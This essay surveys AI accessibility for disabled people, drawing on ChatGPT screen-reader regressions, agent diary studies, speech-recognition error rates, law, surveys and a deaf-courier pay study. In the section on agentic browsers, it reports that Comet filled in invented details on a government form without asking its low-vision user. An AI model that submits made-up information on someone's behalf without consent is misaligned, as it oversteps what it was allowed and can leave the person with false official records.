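PaulMartz (2026) reported in *Changes to ChatGPT on MacOS* that, on about 17 March 2026, VoiceOver began cutting off the last few words of replies on the ChatGPT website. By 24 March it no longer read replies at all and said only "Response complete". Another blind user in the discussion had always silenced the automatic reading and preferred to go through the text at their own pace, so an option to turn it on or off would have suited both users.

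In July 2026, Darren12 found in *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* that pressing Enter on "Deep Research", a feature that writes long reports, could turn on the microphone instead. Some users got around this by having their screen reader, NVDA, imitate a mouse click. In the new Windows app, the menu containing Deep Research was invisible to the screen reader.

These losses of access lasted days or weeks, compared with 22 years for the telephone receiver, because one company could send everyone a repair. But easy updates also let a company break access more often, and each new product starts a new delay in accessibility. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI’s New Atlas Browser on Mac* found icons that VoiceOver announced by their file names. In October 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT include calculators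 and games in its replies, which can keep growing while the model continues to work. Such replies have no obvious point at which to announce that they are complete.

### Whether the answer suits the person

A chat page can work perfectly with a screen reader and still give a blind person an answer they cannot safely use. In the 2023 safety document for its image model, OpenAI advised blind users not to rely on the model for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street.

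Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* that this problem will not disappear as models improve. They collected 778 tasks from 417 publications on helping blind and low-vision people. Reading accounted for 293 of them, moving about safely for 253, questions about the user's surroundings for 141, and handling objects for 91. Researchers chose which tasks to study, so the counts reflect research interests as much as daily needs, although A11y explained (2026) calls the tasks "real-world assistance instances" in *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?*

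Hu and colleagues mainly argue that developers assume a user can spot a mistake by looking at the screen and easily undo it. A blind person who hears that a crossing is clear can do neither. Long spoken answers also compete for attention with traffic noise, and a photograph of a medicine label reveals private information. They want assistants to ask for a better photograph, or decline to answer, when the evidence is poor.

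If a model misread 2% of labels, and sighted people caught 90% of the errors while blind people caught 10%, sighted people would act on wrong readings of 0.2% of labels and blind people on 1.8%, nine times as many. For a blind person to be as safe, the model would need an error rate of about 0.22%. A better model lowers both risks but leaves the ratio between them at nine, so Hu and colleagues are right that general improvement doesn't remove the inequality. Their claim that failures persist in models with strong general abilities goes further than their evidence, because they did not run the 778 tasks on any model and the tests they cite used older systems such as GPT-4o.

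An answer can also be accurate but in the wrong form. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled Americans who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The participants usually got suitable answers by stating a need, such as a description "the way you'd tell a blind person" or a restaurant without stairs, and mostly didn't mention their diagnosis. Memory features saved them from repeating their needs, but the assistants also used stored facts where they weren't relevant, as when a disability mentioned in a medical question affected an answer about something else.

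### Agents that operate the computer

A computer-use agent is a program that follows instructions in ordinary language by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It could help blind people use badly designed software, because it can recognise a magnifying glass on a button that has no label.

The most realistic test so far is *Are We There Yet?*, a diary study by Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026). Eight blind people installed an agent on their own Windows computers and used it for three weeks in 12 programs, mostly Microsoft Office. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the researchers built it to work with screen readers because existing agents are designed for users who can watch the screen. The participants gave it 1,258 commands, which the researchers later repeated with four other models. Four people judged every result.

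| Model | Completed | Partly done | Failed | Steps finished in partly done tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 61% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 53% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet could be chance. The third column is more worrying, because all five models left about a third of the tasks half done, even though the better ones failed outright less often. A sighted person can see that a page number is on the wrong side, but a blind person has to go through the document to find out what the agent changed and what it missed.

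Many failures had a simple cause. Agents asked for a 15-by-15 table stopped at the largest size on the pop-up grid and did not open the dialog for bigger ones. One agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. Another, asked to add a spreadsheet tab, kept adding tabs because it did not recognise that it had finished. An agent asked to "Save this file as a PDF" chose the format but never pressed Save.

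The 52.5% figure covers only the commands people chose to give. Some participants avoided banking and passwords, and some stopped trying kinds of tasks that had already failed, so the figure for everything they wanted done could be lower. However, all five models date from 2025, and the agents on sale at the end of 2026 are considerably better at computer work. The study also left out websites.

Several participants asked for help when they were stuck, such as being told where they were and which options were available, rather than full automation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, built a tool of that kind, which uses GPT-5 to give screen-reader users step-by-step instructions. Its first set of instructions was enough for 18 of 45 Windows tasks, and the total rose to 43 after up to three further requests for help. The tasks differ from those in the diary study,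 so the two success rates are not comparable, but the increase shows how much follow-up requests can help.

AI agents are also hard for a blind person to supervise. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks, then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks. Claude completed 78.3% when it could use a mouse and see the whole screen, 41.7% with only a keyboard, which is how most screen-reader users work, and 28.3% with the screen magnified to 150%. The first figure is the relevant one for someone who just wants a job done, but the other two matter if a person wants to follow the agent's steps, take over halfway or learn the method.

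Perplexity's Comet browser, a commercial product, had the same weakness in a small trial in May 2026. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes one engineer with very low vision using it by voice. Comet made no sound while carrying out a task, so he knew it was busy only because he could make out a coloured animation. On a government form, it filled in invented details without asking him. He still thought such browsers would matter a great deal for accessibility, though a technology professional may be more forgiving than most users.

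Agents may also need accessible pages, because many read the same hidden names and roles that screen readers use. AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility fixes, tested this in September 2026 with 1,560 attempts on six websites. On the site with the most faults, agents completed 31% of tasks before repairs and 96% after, according to A11y explained. The claim helps AudioEye sell its product, and these figures cover only the worst of the six sites. The academic studies above did not compare the same site before and after repairs.

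Price also limits general access. OpenAI's always-on agents, released in September 2026, were at first available only on its more expensive plans, and individual subscribers in most of Europe could not get them. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, reports that blind technologists worry about usage-based pricing, because people who depend on a tool all day will pay more than occasional users.

### Speech that software does not recognise

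Voice control should help people whose hands make typing difficult, but many conditions that affect the hands, such as cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease, also affect speech. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "turn on the kitchen light" and the software transcribes it as "turn the chicken light", one of the five words is missing and one is wrong, so the word error rate is 40%. In 2017, Microsoft reported a rate of 5.1% on recorded telephone conversations between people without conditions that affect speech.

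For other speakers, error rates have been several times higher. In 2021, Green and colleagues, working with Google, tested speech recognition on 432 people with disordered speech and found that standard software had a median error rate of 31%. Adjusting the software to each person, using at least 300 phrases that person had recorded, cut the median to 4.6%, which was better than human transcribers. Apple researchers found in 2023 that a consumer system got 25.4% of words wrong for 91 people who stutter, partly because it treated pauses as the ends of sentences. Changes that needed no recordings from the user cut the rate to 9.9%.

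Training a speech recognizer on one user's voice takes work from that user. Google's Project Relate, an app opened for testing in 2021, asked each person to record 500 phrases, which is tiring for anyone who finds speaking an effort. The alternative is to train one model on many people with atypical speech. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with funding from five large technology companies, has been collecting recordings for this since 2022. In its 2025 competition, the best entry had an error rate of 8.1% on recordings from more than 500 people.

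These averages don't show how well the products work for people with the most severe impairments. The error rate also counts all mistakes equally, though some are worse than a garbled word. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, inserted whole unspoken phrases when transcribing 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% of recordings from others. Long pauses made this more likely.

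### Web pages that AI writes

AI coding tools could shorten the wait for accessible websites if they wrote accessible pages by default. Aljedaani and colleagues had 88 developers build websites with ChatGPT in 2024, and 84% of the sites had accessibility faults. When the developers asked ChatGPT to repair its own code, it fixed about 70% of the faults, so its lack of knowledge was only part of the problem.

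Some of the remaining accessibility problems come from what people ask AI to do. In 2025, Mowar and colleagues watched 16 developers without accessibility training use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The developers rarely asked for accessible code, left placeholder text in image descriptions, and could not tell whether the result met the accessibility standard.

In 2025, Suh and colleagues made a better comparison, between code written by AI models and code written by people. Code from GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, was often more accessible than the human code, particularly in colour contrast and image descriptions, but weaker in ARIA, the extra code for screen readers. This doesn't fit well with the theory that AI-assisted coding caused the setback in WebAIM's 2026 scan of home pages, where low contrast became more common and missing image descriptions became less common.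 All three studies used models that are now at least a year old, and current models write much larger parts of a site with less supervision.

### Which laws reach AI products

The accessibility laws that apply to an AI product depend on who provides it and what it is part of. A city that puts a chatbot on its website can have different legal duties from the company that makes the chatbot and offers it on its own site.

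| Law | AI products that it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with Disabilities Act, businesses | chatbots on business websites, where courts accept that the Act covers websites | any technical standard |
| The same Act, state and local governments | chatbots in government websites and apps, from April 2027 or 2028 | chatbots that people use privately |
| Section 508 | AI that federal agencies buy or build | everyone else's purchases |
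| 2010 US communications law | messaging services that connect people | conversations with a machine |
| European Accessibility Act | chatbots that are part of an online shop or a bank's service | arguably, a chatbot used on its own |
| EU AI Act | systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, once those duties take effect | most general chatbots |

The 2010 law came closest to unintentionally covering chatbots. It requires electronic messaging services to be accessible, but Congress defined these as services that carry text messages "between individuals", which excludes conversations with software. It is less certain whether the European Accessibility Act covers stand-alone chatbots. The Act covers buying a subscription online, as a consumer transaction, but does not list AI assistants as a service.

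Even where a law applies, its protection depends on which version of the web accessibility standard, WCAG, it uses. WCAG 2.1 added a rule that status messages must reach a screen reader without the user having to look for them. The rule covers the progress of a process and the result of an action, so it applies to messages such as "Assistant is responding" and "Response complete". The US rule for state and local governments uses WCAG 2.1. Section 508 still uses WCAG 2.0, which lacks the status message rule, so that rule doesn't stop a federal agency from buying a chatbot that never tells screen reader users when a reply is complete.

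One provision of Section 508 might cover AI coding tools. It requires software for creating content to let users produce work that meets the standard, and a program that writes web pages fits that description. But the software only has to make accessible pages possible, and the 2024 experiment suggests that most developers would not get them unless they asked for them.

None of these laws sets a standard for how accurate a model's answers to disabled people must be. WCAG requires an image to have a description that serves the same purpose as the image, and a publisher who gets the description wrong can be at fault. But when a blind person photographs their own medicine bottle and an assistant misreads the dose, there is no publisher and no web page to test.

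## Who uses AI and who gains from it so far

Blind people with iPhones have had a usable version of ChatGPT since May 2023, but they may not use it, and using it may not help them earn more, pass a course or manage with less help. Release dates are enough to measure access, but measuring use takes a survey of the whole population, and measuring gains takes a comparison of people's work or lives with and without the tool. For disabled people, there is less evidence about use than about access, and even less about gains.

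### How many disabled people use AI

*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled Americans, conducted for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025. Only people who already used AI were recruited, which excluded anyone kept away by bad design, cost or distrust. The results therefore cannot show whether disabled people are less likely to use AI.

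The participants were also unusually well off. At least 72% had a bachelor's degree or higher, and 1,462 of the 1,735 had jobs. Even if every nondisabled participant was working, at least 74% of the disabled ones were too, about twice the rate among all working-age disabled Americans. The definition of AI was broad and included automatic captions and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which 88% of participants used.

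The US Census Bureau included questions about AI in a national survey that sampled about 30,000 households in June 2025 (*New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026). In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (2026), Ford and Ford analysed 7,209 responses, weighted them to match the population, and estimated AI use at 57%. They compared people by age, income, education, sex, race, teleworking and type of area, but not by disability. The Bureau publishes the individual answers, so researchers may be able to compare use by disability without a new survey.

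Such a comparison would have two weaknesses. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*, the 57% are adults who reported that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, so a disabled woman who lives with a son who uses ChatGPT would count even if she never used AI herself. The survey was also online, so it missed people who never use the internet, who are disproportionately disabled.

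Ford and Ford's breakdowns do allow a rough estimate of the gap to expect from education, age and income alone. AI use was 42% among people who had not been to college and averaged 66% among everyone else. In Pew's 2010 survey, 61% of disabled adults had no more than a high school education, against 40% of other adults. If disability itself made no difference, use would be:

- Disabled adults: 0.61 × 42% + 0.39 × 66% = 51%
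- Nondisabled adults: 0.40 × 42% + 0.60 × 66% = 56%

Education alone would therefore produce a gap of about 5 points. The same calculation gives about 4 points for age and between 4 and 5 for income. These effects overlap, because people with less education also tend to have lower incomes, so the combined gap should be between 5 and 13 points. The estimate relies on old data about who is disabled, but future survey results can be compared with it. A measured gap well above 13 points would suggest that AI products themselves are excluding disabled people.

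The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks in their jobs. Among those who had used it in the past week, 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter thought it had saved them less than an hour. Silverman and colleagues found that 68% of their employed participants used AI at work, with no major difference between disabled and nondisabled people.

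But even if disabled workers use AI as much as other workers, a much smaller share of disabled people may use it at work, because fewer of them have jobs. About 35% of working-age disabled Americans are employed, compared with 74% of other working-age Americans. If 55% of the workers in each group use AI in their jobs, that is 19% of all working-age disabled people and 41% of other working-age people. Most disabled people would therefore miss out on any time or money that AI saves at work, even if every tool worked perfectly with a screen reader.

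### The education gap in 16 European countries

Because disabled people have less formal education on average, the education gap in AI use affects how many of them use it. Watanabe's comparison of this gap with the internet's uses the European Union's official surveys of people aged 16 to 74 and works like this:

1. Take the share of people in a country who used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey.
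2. Find the year when the share using the internet was closest to that figure. Drop the country if the two shares differ by more than five points.
3. For each technology, subtract the rate of use among people who left education by the end of lower secondary school from the rate among people with a degree or similar qualification.
4. Compare the two gaps.

In Spain, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025, close to the 36.6% who used the internet in 2003. The gap in use was 30.4 points for AI (50.6% against 20.2%) and 56.3 points for the internet (71.2% against 14.9%). Across the 16 countries with such a match, the median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. The AI gap was smaller in every country except North Macedonia, where the two gaps were almost equal.

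Another 19 countries had no match. In most of them, including Germany, France and Sweden, the internet was already more widely used when records began than AI was in 2025. The results therefore mainly describe southern and eastern European countries, where the internet spread later.

Watanabe tested the finding in several ways. In the table, the median ratio between the two education groups' rates of use was about 2.8 for AI and 3.9 for the internet.

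| Comparison | Countries | Median change in gap, AI minus internet | Countries where the AI ratio was smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 16 | −27.6 points | 13 |
| Without countries matched to their first year of internet data | 11 | −25.8 | 9 |
| Shares within 2.5 points of each other | 10 | −22.5 | 7 |
| Ages 25 to 54 only | 12 | −21.7 | 10 |
| Matched on use among people with a middle level of education | 8 | −10.0 | 8 |
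| Internet rates adjusted to the education mix of 2025 | 7 | −11.5 | 6 |

Watanabe calls the ratio result fragile. Without the five countries in the second row, nine of the remaining eleven still have a smaller ratio for AI, but that split could be chance. Ratios are also unstable when one of the rates is very small. In Romania in 2006, 65.8% of the most educated group used the internet and 1.7% of the least educated did, a ratio of 39.

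The result in points holds up better, but its size depends on how the method treats the growth in higher education. Suppose that 70% of graduates and 20% of everyone else use a technology. Overall use is then 27.5% in a country where 15% of people are graduates, and 37.5% where 35% are. The two countries would appear to be at different stages even though the gap between graduates and everyone else is the same. Europe has many more graduates now than in 2005, so matching on overall use is not quite a fair comparison. The last two rows of the table adjust for this in different ways, and both cut the improvement to 10 or 11 points.

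Age also complicates the comparison. In Czechia, AI use was higher among the least educated group (47.2%) than in the whole population (35.4%), probably because that group includes teenagers who are still at school. But when Watanabe looked only at people aged 25 to 54, the percentage-point gap was also smaller for AI in all 12 countries.

A later technology does not automatically have a smaller education gap. Watanabe ran the same comparison for online banking, which spread after the internet, and found a larger ratio than the internet's in 12 of 15 countries and no clear difference in percentage points.

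This is mildly good news for disabled people, since the part of their disadvantage that comes from education may be smaller for AI than it was for the internet. It doesn't change the part that comes from unlabelled buttons and replies that screen readers don't announce. The surveys also count someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months as a user, the same as someone who works with it all day. Watanabe also cites American research by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which found that generative AI was spreading across education groups much as the personal computer had, although they compared the two by years since launch.

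### What disabled users do with AI

The American Foundation for the Blind's survey is more useful for comparing people who already use AI.

| | Disabled participants | Nondisabled participants |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to describe images | 44% | 26% |
| Used AI captions | 43% | 39% |
| Used AI for writing or notes | 58% | 64% |
| Used AI to describe images at work | 32% | 13% |
| Used AI captions at work | 25% | 14% |
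| Met an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI | 10% | 4% |

The gap in image description is far too large to be due to chance. The four-point gap in captions could be due to chance even in a random sample of this size, and this sample was not random. The gap in writing runs the other way, and age may be part of the reason, since 71% of participants aged 18 to 25 used AI for writing, compared with 43% of those over 65.

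Image description has also spread beyond the people who seem to need it most. About 470 disabled participants used it, but only 368 were blind or had low vision, so at least a fifth of these users had some other disability. Captions have similarly long had more hearing users than deaf ones.

Among participants who used AI for writing, 55% of those with little or no sight found it extremely helpful, compared with 47% of sighted participants. Participants with little or no sight were also much more likely to use a voice assistant to dictate messages (82% against 54%) or hear the news (69% against 43%). Some disabled students used AI to break assignments into small steps, and one valued having a patient AI tutor.

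Participants were less positive about AI at work. Of those who used it there, 56% thought it made their job easier and 44% thought it made their job harder, again with no major difference by disability.

### Hiring tests, insurance and driverless cars

Disabled people also encounter AI that someone else has chosen for them. Silverman and colleagues found that 42% of participants who had looked for work in the past two years had taken an automated test or interview, with the same rate among disabled and nondisabled people. Some of these were multiple-choice tests that didn't use AI. Among the roughly 136 disabled people who took one, 15.4% had trouble with it other than a lack of time or a need to change their computer settings, compared with 4.9% of about 61 nondisabled people. The second figure is only three people, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

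The survey's individual accounts are more informative than its percentages. A blind applicant faced a speaking test that warned against having any other program open, so they closed their screen reader and paid a friend to click the buttons. Another had to answer questions about pictures and asked ChatGPT to describe them, but the descriptions kept changing. A third applicant, who could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right, needed a caregiver's help to film their face from every side. Each of these applicants had help from a person or a tool. The survey cannot count applicants who gave up on a form before they reached the test.

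The gap is bigger in healthcare, but its link to AI is weaker. In the previous two years, 27.7% of disabled participants had been denied treatment or payment, compared with 10.8% of nondisabled participants. Among those who had been denied, 47% of disabled and 35% of nondisabled participants suspected that AI had played a part. Silverman and colleagues point out that these answers don't show which denials involved AI, and nearly a quarter of the cases involved a doctor declining to approve a treatment rather than an insurer refusing to pay. Disabled people also need more care, so they make more claims that an insurer could reject. A fair test would compare denials per claim before and after insurers started using AI.

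Driverless cars could change blind people's lives more than almost any other use of AI. In the survey, 74% of blind and low-vision participants considered their development important, compared with 42% of nondisabled participants. Only 165 participants had ridden in one, including 35 who were blind or had low vision. Of those 35, 49% described the ride as fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. Blind and low-vision riders had trouble finding the car, lacked audible signals, and sometimes got out at the wrong spot because setting an exact destination meant moving a pin on a map. A wheelchair user noted that most driverless cars have no way for a person to get a power wheelchair in and out alone.

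Price and location further limited use, and general access to driverless cars has barely begun. Only 36% of riders could afford a driverless ride whenever they needed one, and several had tried one only while travelling because no company offered them at home.

### Disabled people's trust in AI

USAFacts reports that 14% of Americans in the June 2025 Census survey trusted the information AI gave them. Silverman and colleagues found that disabled users' confidence depended on the tool. Among people who used image descriptions, 56.3% of disabled users rated them mostly accurate, compared with 46.4% of nondisabled users. For captions, the figures were 50.5% of disabled users and 58.5% of nondisabled users.

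Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people can detect mistakes in captions more easily than mistakes in descriptions. This makes sense for image descriptions, because a blind person often has nothing to check a plausible description against. The explanation is weaker for captions, because about 460 disabled participants used them but only 88 participants were deaf or hard of hearing, so at least four in five disabled caption users were neither. Disabled users may depend on captions more and so notice more of their faults.

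About 19% of disabled people who used image descriptions had experienced a mistake that hurt them or made life harder, compared with about 9% of nondisabled users, even though disabled users rated the descriptions as more accurate. For captions, the figures were about 16% and 6%. (Each rate is the number of people who described harm divided by the approximate number who used the tool.) An error can do more harm to someone reading a tax form than to someone captioning holiday photographs. One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". They now check medicine labels with a person.

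Privacy mattered as much as accuracy. Among blind and low-vision users, 60% would rather have AI read a sensitive document than ask a human reader if the tool deleted the picture or kept it on their own device, but only 16% would if it sent the picture to a technology company. Among sighted users, the share fell from 55% to 21%.

Slightly fewer disabled people (36%) than nondisabled people (43%) put protecting their privacy ahead of the efficiency and independence that AI offers. This may be because a blind person who wants to read a bank statement, for example, gives up some privacy whether they ask a neighbour or use a company's AI. But disabled participants were no keener on chatbots. If technical support required an account number, 75% of them preferred a human, compared with 69% of nondisabled participants.

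### Deaf couriers in China

The best evidence of a measurable gain comes from food delivery. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) studied deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers using records provided by one of China's two main delivery platforms, which employs millions of people.

Couriers rarely need to talk to anyone until the last few minutes of a delivery. Most Chinese customers live in large gated complexes, so couriers often have to phone for a door code or directions, and some customers expect a call when the food arrives. Before the platform introduced the tool, deaf couriers earned 10% less per hour than nondisabled couriers, Chen and Hoffman said in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026). The platform paid both groups the same for each order, but deaf couriers took longer on each delivery. They also got at least 30% more bad ratings, and each bad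 rating brought a fine. Fines accounted for about a tenth of the pay gap.

In mid-2022 the platform introduced a calling system for deaf couriers. The courier picks a ready-made message or types one, such as a request for the door code, and the system phones the customer and reads it in a natural-sounding voice. It also tells the customer that the courier has a hearing impairment. The system predates ChatGPT and is much narrower than a chatbot, since it only makes phone calls that deaf couriers could not make alone.

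Chen and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups changed:

effect = (deaf couriers' pay after − before) − (nondisabled couriers' pay after − before)

Suppose that nondisabled couriers' hourly pay rose from 100 to 104 and deaf couriers' from 90 to 97. Deaf couriers gained 7, but nondisabled couriers also gained 4, perhaps because restaurants were busier, so the estimated effect of the tool is 3. The pay gap falls from 10% to 6.7%. These amounts are invented, but the study's main result is also that the tool closed about a third of the gap.

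*How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the gap shrank by more than half, from 8% to 3%. But Chen and colleagues give one third in both their abstract and their interview, so that is the better figure for now. They reissued their paper in June 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, but EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists its full text as "temporarily unavailable pending an update", so the estimate may still change.

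The tool improved deaf couriers' speed more than their hourly pay. It closed about three-quarters of the gap between deaf and other couriers in time taken over the final stage, two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings, and all of the gap in very late deliveries. Deaf couriers then worked even longer hours than before, which held down the rise in their pay per hour. Jamison puts the growth in their income at 11%. If so, between half and two-thirds of the extra money came from working longer, depending on which pay-gap figures are right. Deaf couriers were already less likely to quit than other couriers, and the tool widened that difference. They may have liked the job more, or had few other job options.

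The study assumes that the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel without the tool. China still had strict pandemic controls in mid-2022 and dropped them that December, so a change in how couriers got into buildings could have affected deaf couriers differently. That is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because nearly all of it came at the customer's door, where the tool works, and the gains were concentrated among couriers with profound hearing loss, who cannot hear even a shout. A general change in the delivery business would probably have helped people with milder hearing loss too.

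No law required the platform to do this. Deaf couriers were already more profitable than others because they worked longer hours and stayed with the platform longer, and the tool made them more profitable still. The rival platform soon introduced a similar system, and the results were the same when the researchers left out the months when only one platform had it. Taobao Shangou, a large Chinese delivery service, has a communication programme that has reached more than 5,000 deaf couriers, according to Shine, a Shanghai news site.

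Steven Davis, who conducted the Hoover interview, saw the episode as an argument against regulations that slow AI down. Hoffman agreed that the government had little to do in this case, but thought public support might be justified for rarer disabilities. About 8% of Chinese adults have moderate to severe hearing loss, so a platform with millions of couriers can spread the cost of a tool over many users, while a company with three employees who have a rare speech condition has only those three.

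The study covers only people who already had the work, so it does not show whether AI helps disabled people get hired. Jamison summarises other research that found AI at first reduced disabled people's employment, with larger losses for men, who are more often in routine jobs. The losses later shrank, and could reverse as workers gained skills. Customers also have to accept the technology. A deaf ride-hailing driver told China Daily that some passengers hang up as soon as they hear an AI voice.

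### Disabled programmers and free Copilot

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, made its AI assistant Copilot free to everyone on 18 December 2024. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) compared the public activity of 199 disabled programmers before and after that date and found no broad change.

The researchers looked for disabled GitHub users by searching profiles for words such as "deaf", "autism" and "ADHD", then read the profiles to confirm that people were describing themselves. They dropped the abbreviation "ADD" because all 51 profiles they checked used it in another sense, mostly in the phrase "Add a bio". The final group consisted of 121 people with conditions such as ADHD and autism, 45 who called themselves disabled without further detail, 20 who were blind or had low vision, and 13 who were deaf.

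The researchers counted each person's commits (saved sets of changes) and the lines of code they added or removed. Commits fell in six of the seven groups large enough to test, and lines changed rose in five. Only one of these shifts was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Among the 45 people who called themselves disabled, the median increase in lines changed was 3,097. The changes did not differ significantly between the disability groups and 70 programmers who had not disclosed a disability.

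This is much weaker evidence about AI than the courier study, because the researchers could not see who used Copilot. Copilot had been on sale since 2022, so some of the 199 were probably using it already, and others may never have started. If it raised a new user's output by 20%, and 15% of the group began using it when it became free, the group's average output would rise by only 3%, too little to detect among a few dozen people whose activity varies enormously. About 17% of the disabled programmers and 20% of the others mentioned an AI tool in their commits, but these figures are not rates of use, because programmers don't have to mention the tools they use.

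| | Deaf couriers | Disabled programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the tool | a known group, from a known date | unknown |
| Comparison group | nondisabled couriers on the same platform | 70 programmers, not chosen to match |
| Outcome | pay, speed, ratings, hours | commits and lines of code |
| What the design can show | the effect of one tool on people already in the job | a large change shared by most of the group |

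The lack of change does not show that disabled programmers gain less from AI than others do. Sesari and colleagues cite a two-year study of a Norwegian public agency in which programmers who adopted Copilot felt more productive, but their measured activity did not rise significantly. Lines of code are also a poor measure of better access. In another study they review, blind and low-vision software professionals depended less on sighted colleagues once they had AI tools, a gain that a count of commits would not show.

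The sample also excludes the people for whom AI might matter most. It includes only programmers with at least seven commits before December 2024 and at least five afterwards, so it leaves out any disabled person who began programming in 2025 because AI had made it possible.

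## Forecasting AI's benefits from past delays

The history of accessible technology suggests an argument about who will gain from AI and when:

1. Earlier communication technologies reached disabled people late.
2. They did so for lasting reasons. Each group of disabled customers is small and has low incomes, designers overlook them, and legal duties come late or lack enforcement.
3. The same reasons apply to AI.
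4. AI's benefits will therefore reach disabled people late and unevenly, unless something acts on those reasons.

Even if the argument is right, it may be of little use to someone planning for 2030, because it doesn't give a number of years. Forecasting a date requires further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those.

### Does the argument hold?

Disabled people have tended to get new technology late, but the wait for a first accessible version has ranged from none for early web pages to 88 years for the telephone. They were early users when a product happened to suit them or when its maker needed them as testers. Deaf people probably took up pagers before hearing people did, and blind testers had GPT-4's image descriptions six months before paying customers.

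Some causes of the delays were temporary. AT&T's ban on attachments ended in 1968. The cost of adding speech to a product fell sharply, and by 2006, according to *Over the Horizon*, Hallmark was selling talking greeting cards for 50 cents more than paper ones.

Companies' lack of attention to disabled users lasted longer. Gregg Vanderheiden and Maureen Kaine-Krolak, who worked on the National Council on Disability's *Access to the Information Superhighway and Emerging Information Technologies* (1996), reported that when researchers visited technology companies, almost every executive was unaware either that the company's designs shut people out or that a cheap remedy existed. Many didn't know that disabled people used their products at all.

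The same report described Talking Fingertip, a technique that let blind people use a touchscreen. The screen read aloud whatever the user touched, and a separate button below the screen confirmed the choice. Users could also slide a finger down the left edge to hear a list of everything on the screen. Apple released the first iPhone 11 years later without anything similar, so the two-year wait for VoiceOver was not caused by the lack of a workable idea.

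Executives told the researchers in confidence that a law would help them. They saw access as something they "really should do", but they kept putting required work first. A law would also make their competitors spend the same time on it.

AI products share several of these conditions. No American law requires a stand-alone chatbot to work with a screen reader, updates have repeatedly left blind people unable to use ChatGPT, and people with unusual speech are still a small market. But chatbots mostly produce text, which a screen reader can speak, and a company can fix its chatbot for everyone within days. Sighted customers also want image description, so demand from blind people doesn't have to justify its cost alone.

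The evidence that AI's benefits arrive unevenly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they arrive late. In the European Union data that Watanabe analysed, 49.0% of people with a degree or similar qualification used generative AI in 2025, compared with 22.3% of those with the least education. Among people aged 16 to 24, the rate was 63.8%, about twice the rate for all adults up to 74. Disabled people are older and less educated on average, so these differences would put them behind even if every chatbot worked perfectly with screen readers.

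### Objections to the argument

The delays have shortened so much that they may soon stop mattering. But most of the improvement came from a general speed-up in technology, so a shorter wait can still disadvantage someone as much as a longer one did. Delays also haven't shortened for everyone, since people with atypical speech waited 13 years for Siri to understand them.

A more serious objection is that AI could make inaccessible products usable without changing them. If an agent can operate any website for a blind person, it doesn't matter whether the owner labelled the buttons. That would remove the web's worst accessibility problem, the need for millions of separate publishers to each act.

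Disability experts had a similar hope before AI agents existed. In 2006 the National Council on Disability described a new standard that would let people run a stove or thermostat from their own device, such as a talking phone or a small braille display. The Council foresaw that manufacturers might resist, because customers become loyal to a product through its controls. The standard never became common in household products. An AI agent has the advantage of not needing the manufacturer's agreement, although a website can still try to block it.

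But the agent itself has to be accessible, and most agents are designed for people who can watch the screen. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also found that blind people navigate a task differently from an agent using a mouse, which makes it harder for blind people to take over halfway.

Agents may also depend on the labels they are supposed to make unnecessary. The agents in the diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues received a picture of the screen and a list of each program's controls, and they acted through Microsoft's UI Automation, the successor to its 1997 accessibility interface. Even so, about a quarter of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts (147 of 597) involved actions that did not match the screen, such as pressing a button that did not exist. Another fifth (128) involved controls that the agent could reach only by opening something else first. Newer agents will make fewer of these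 mistakes, but confusing programs will probably remain hard for both agents and people.

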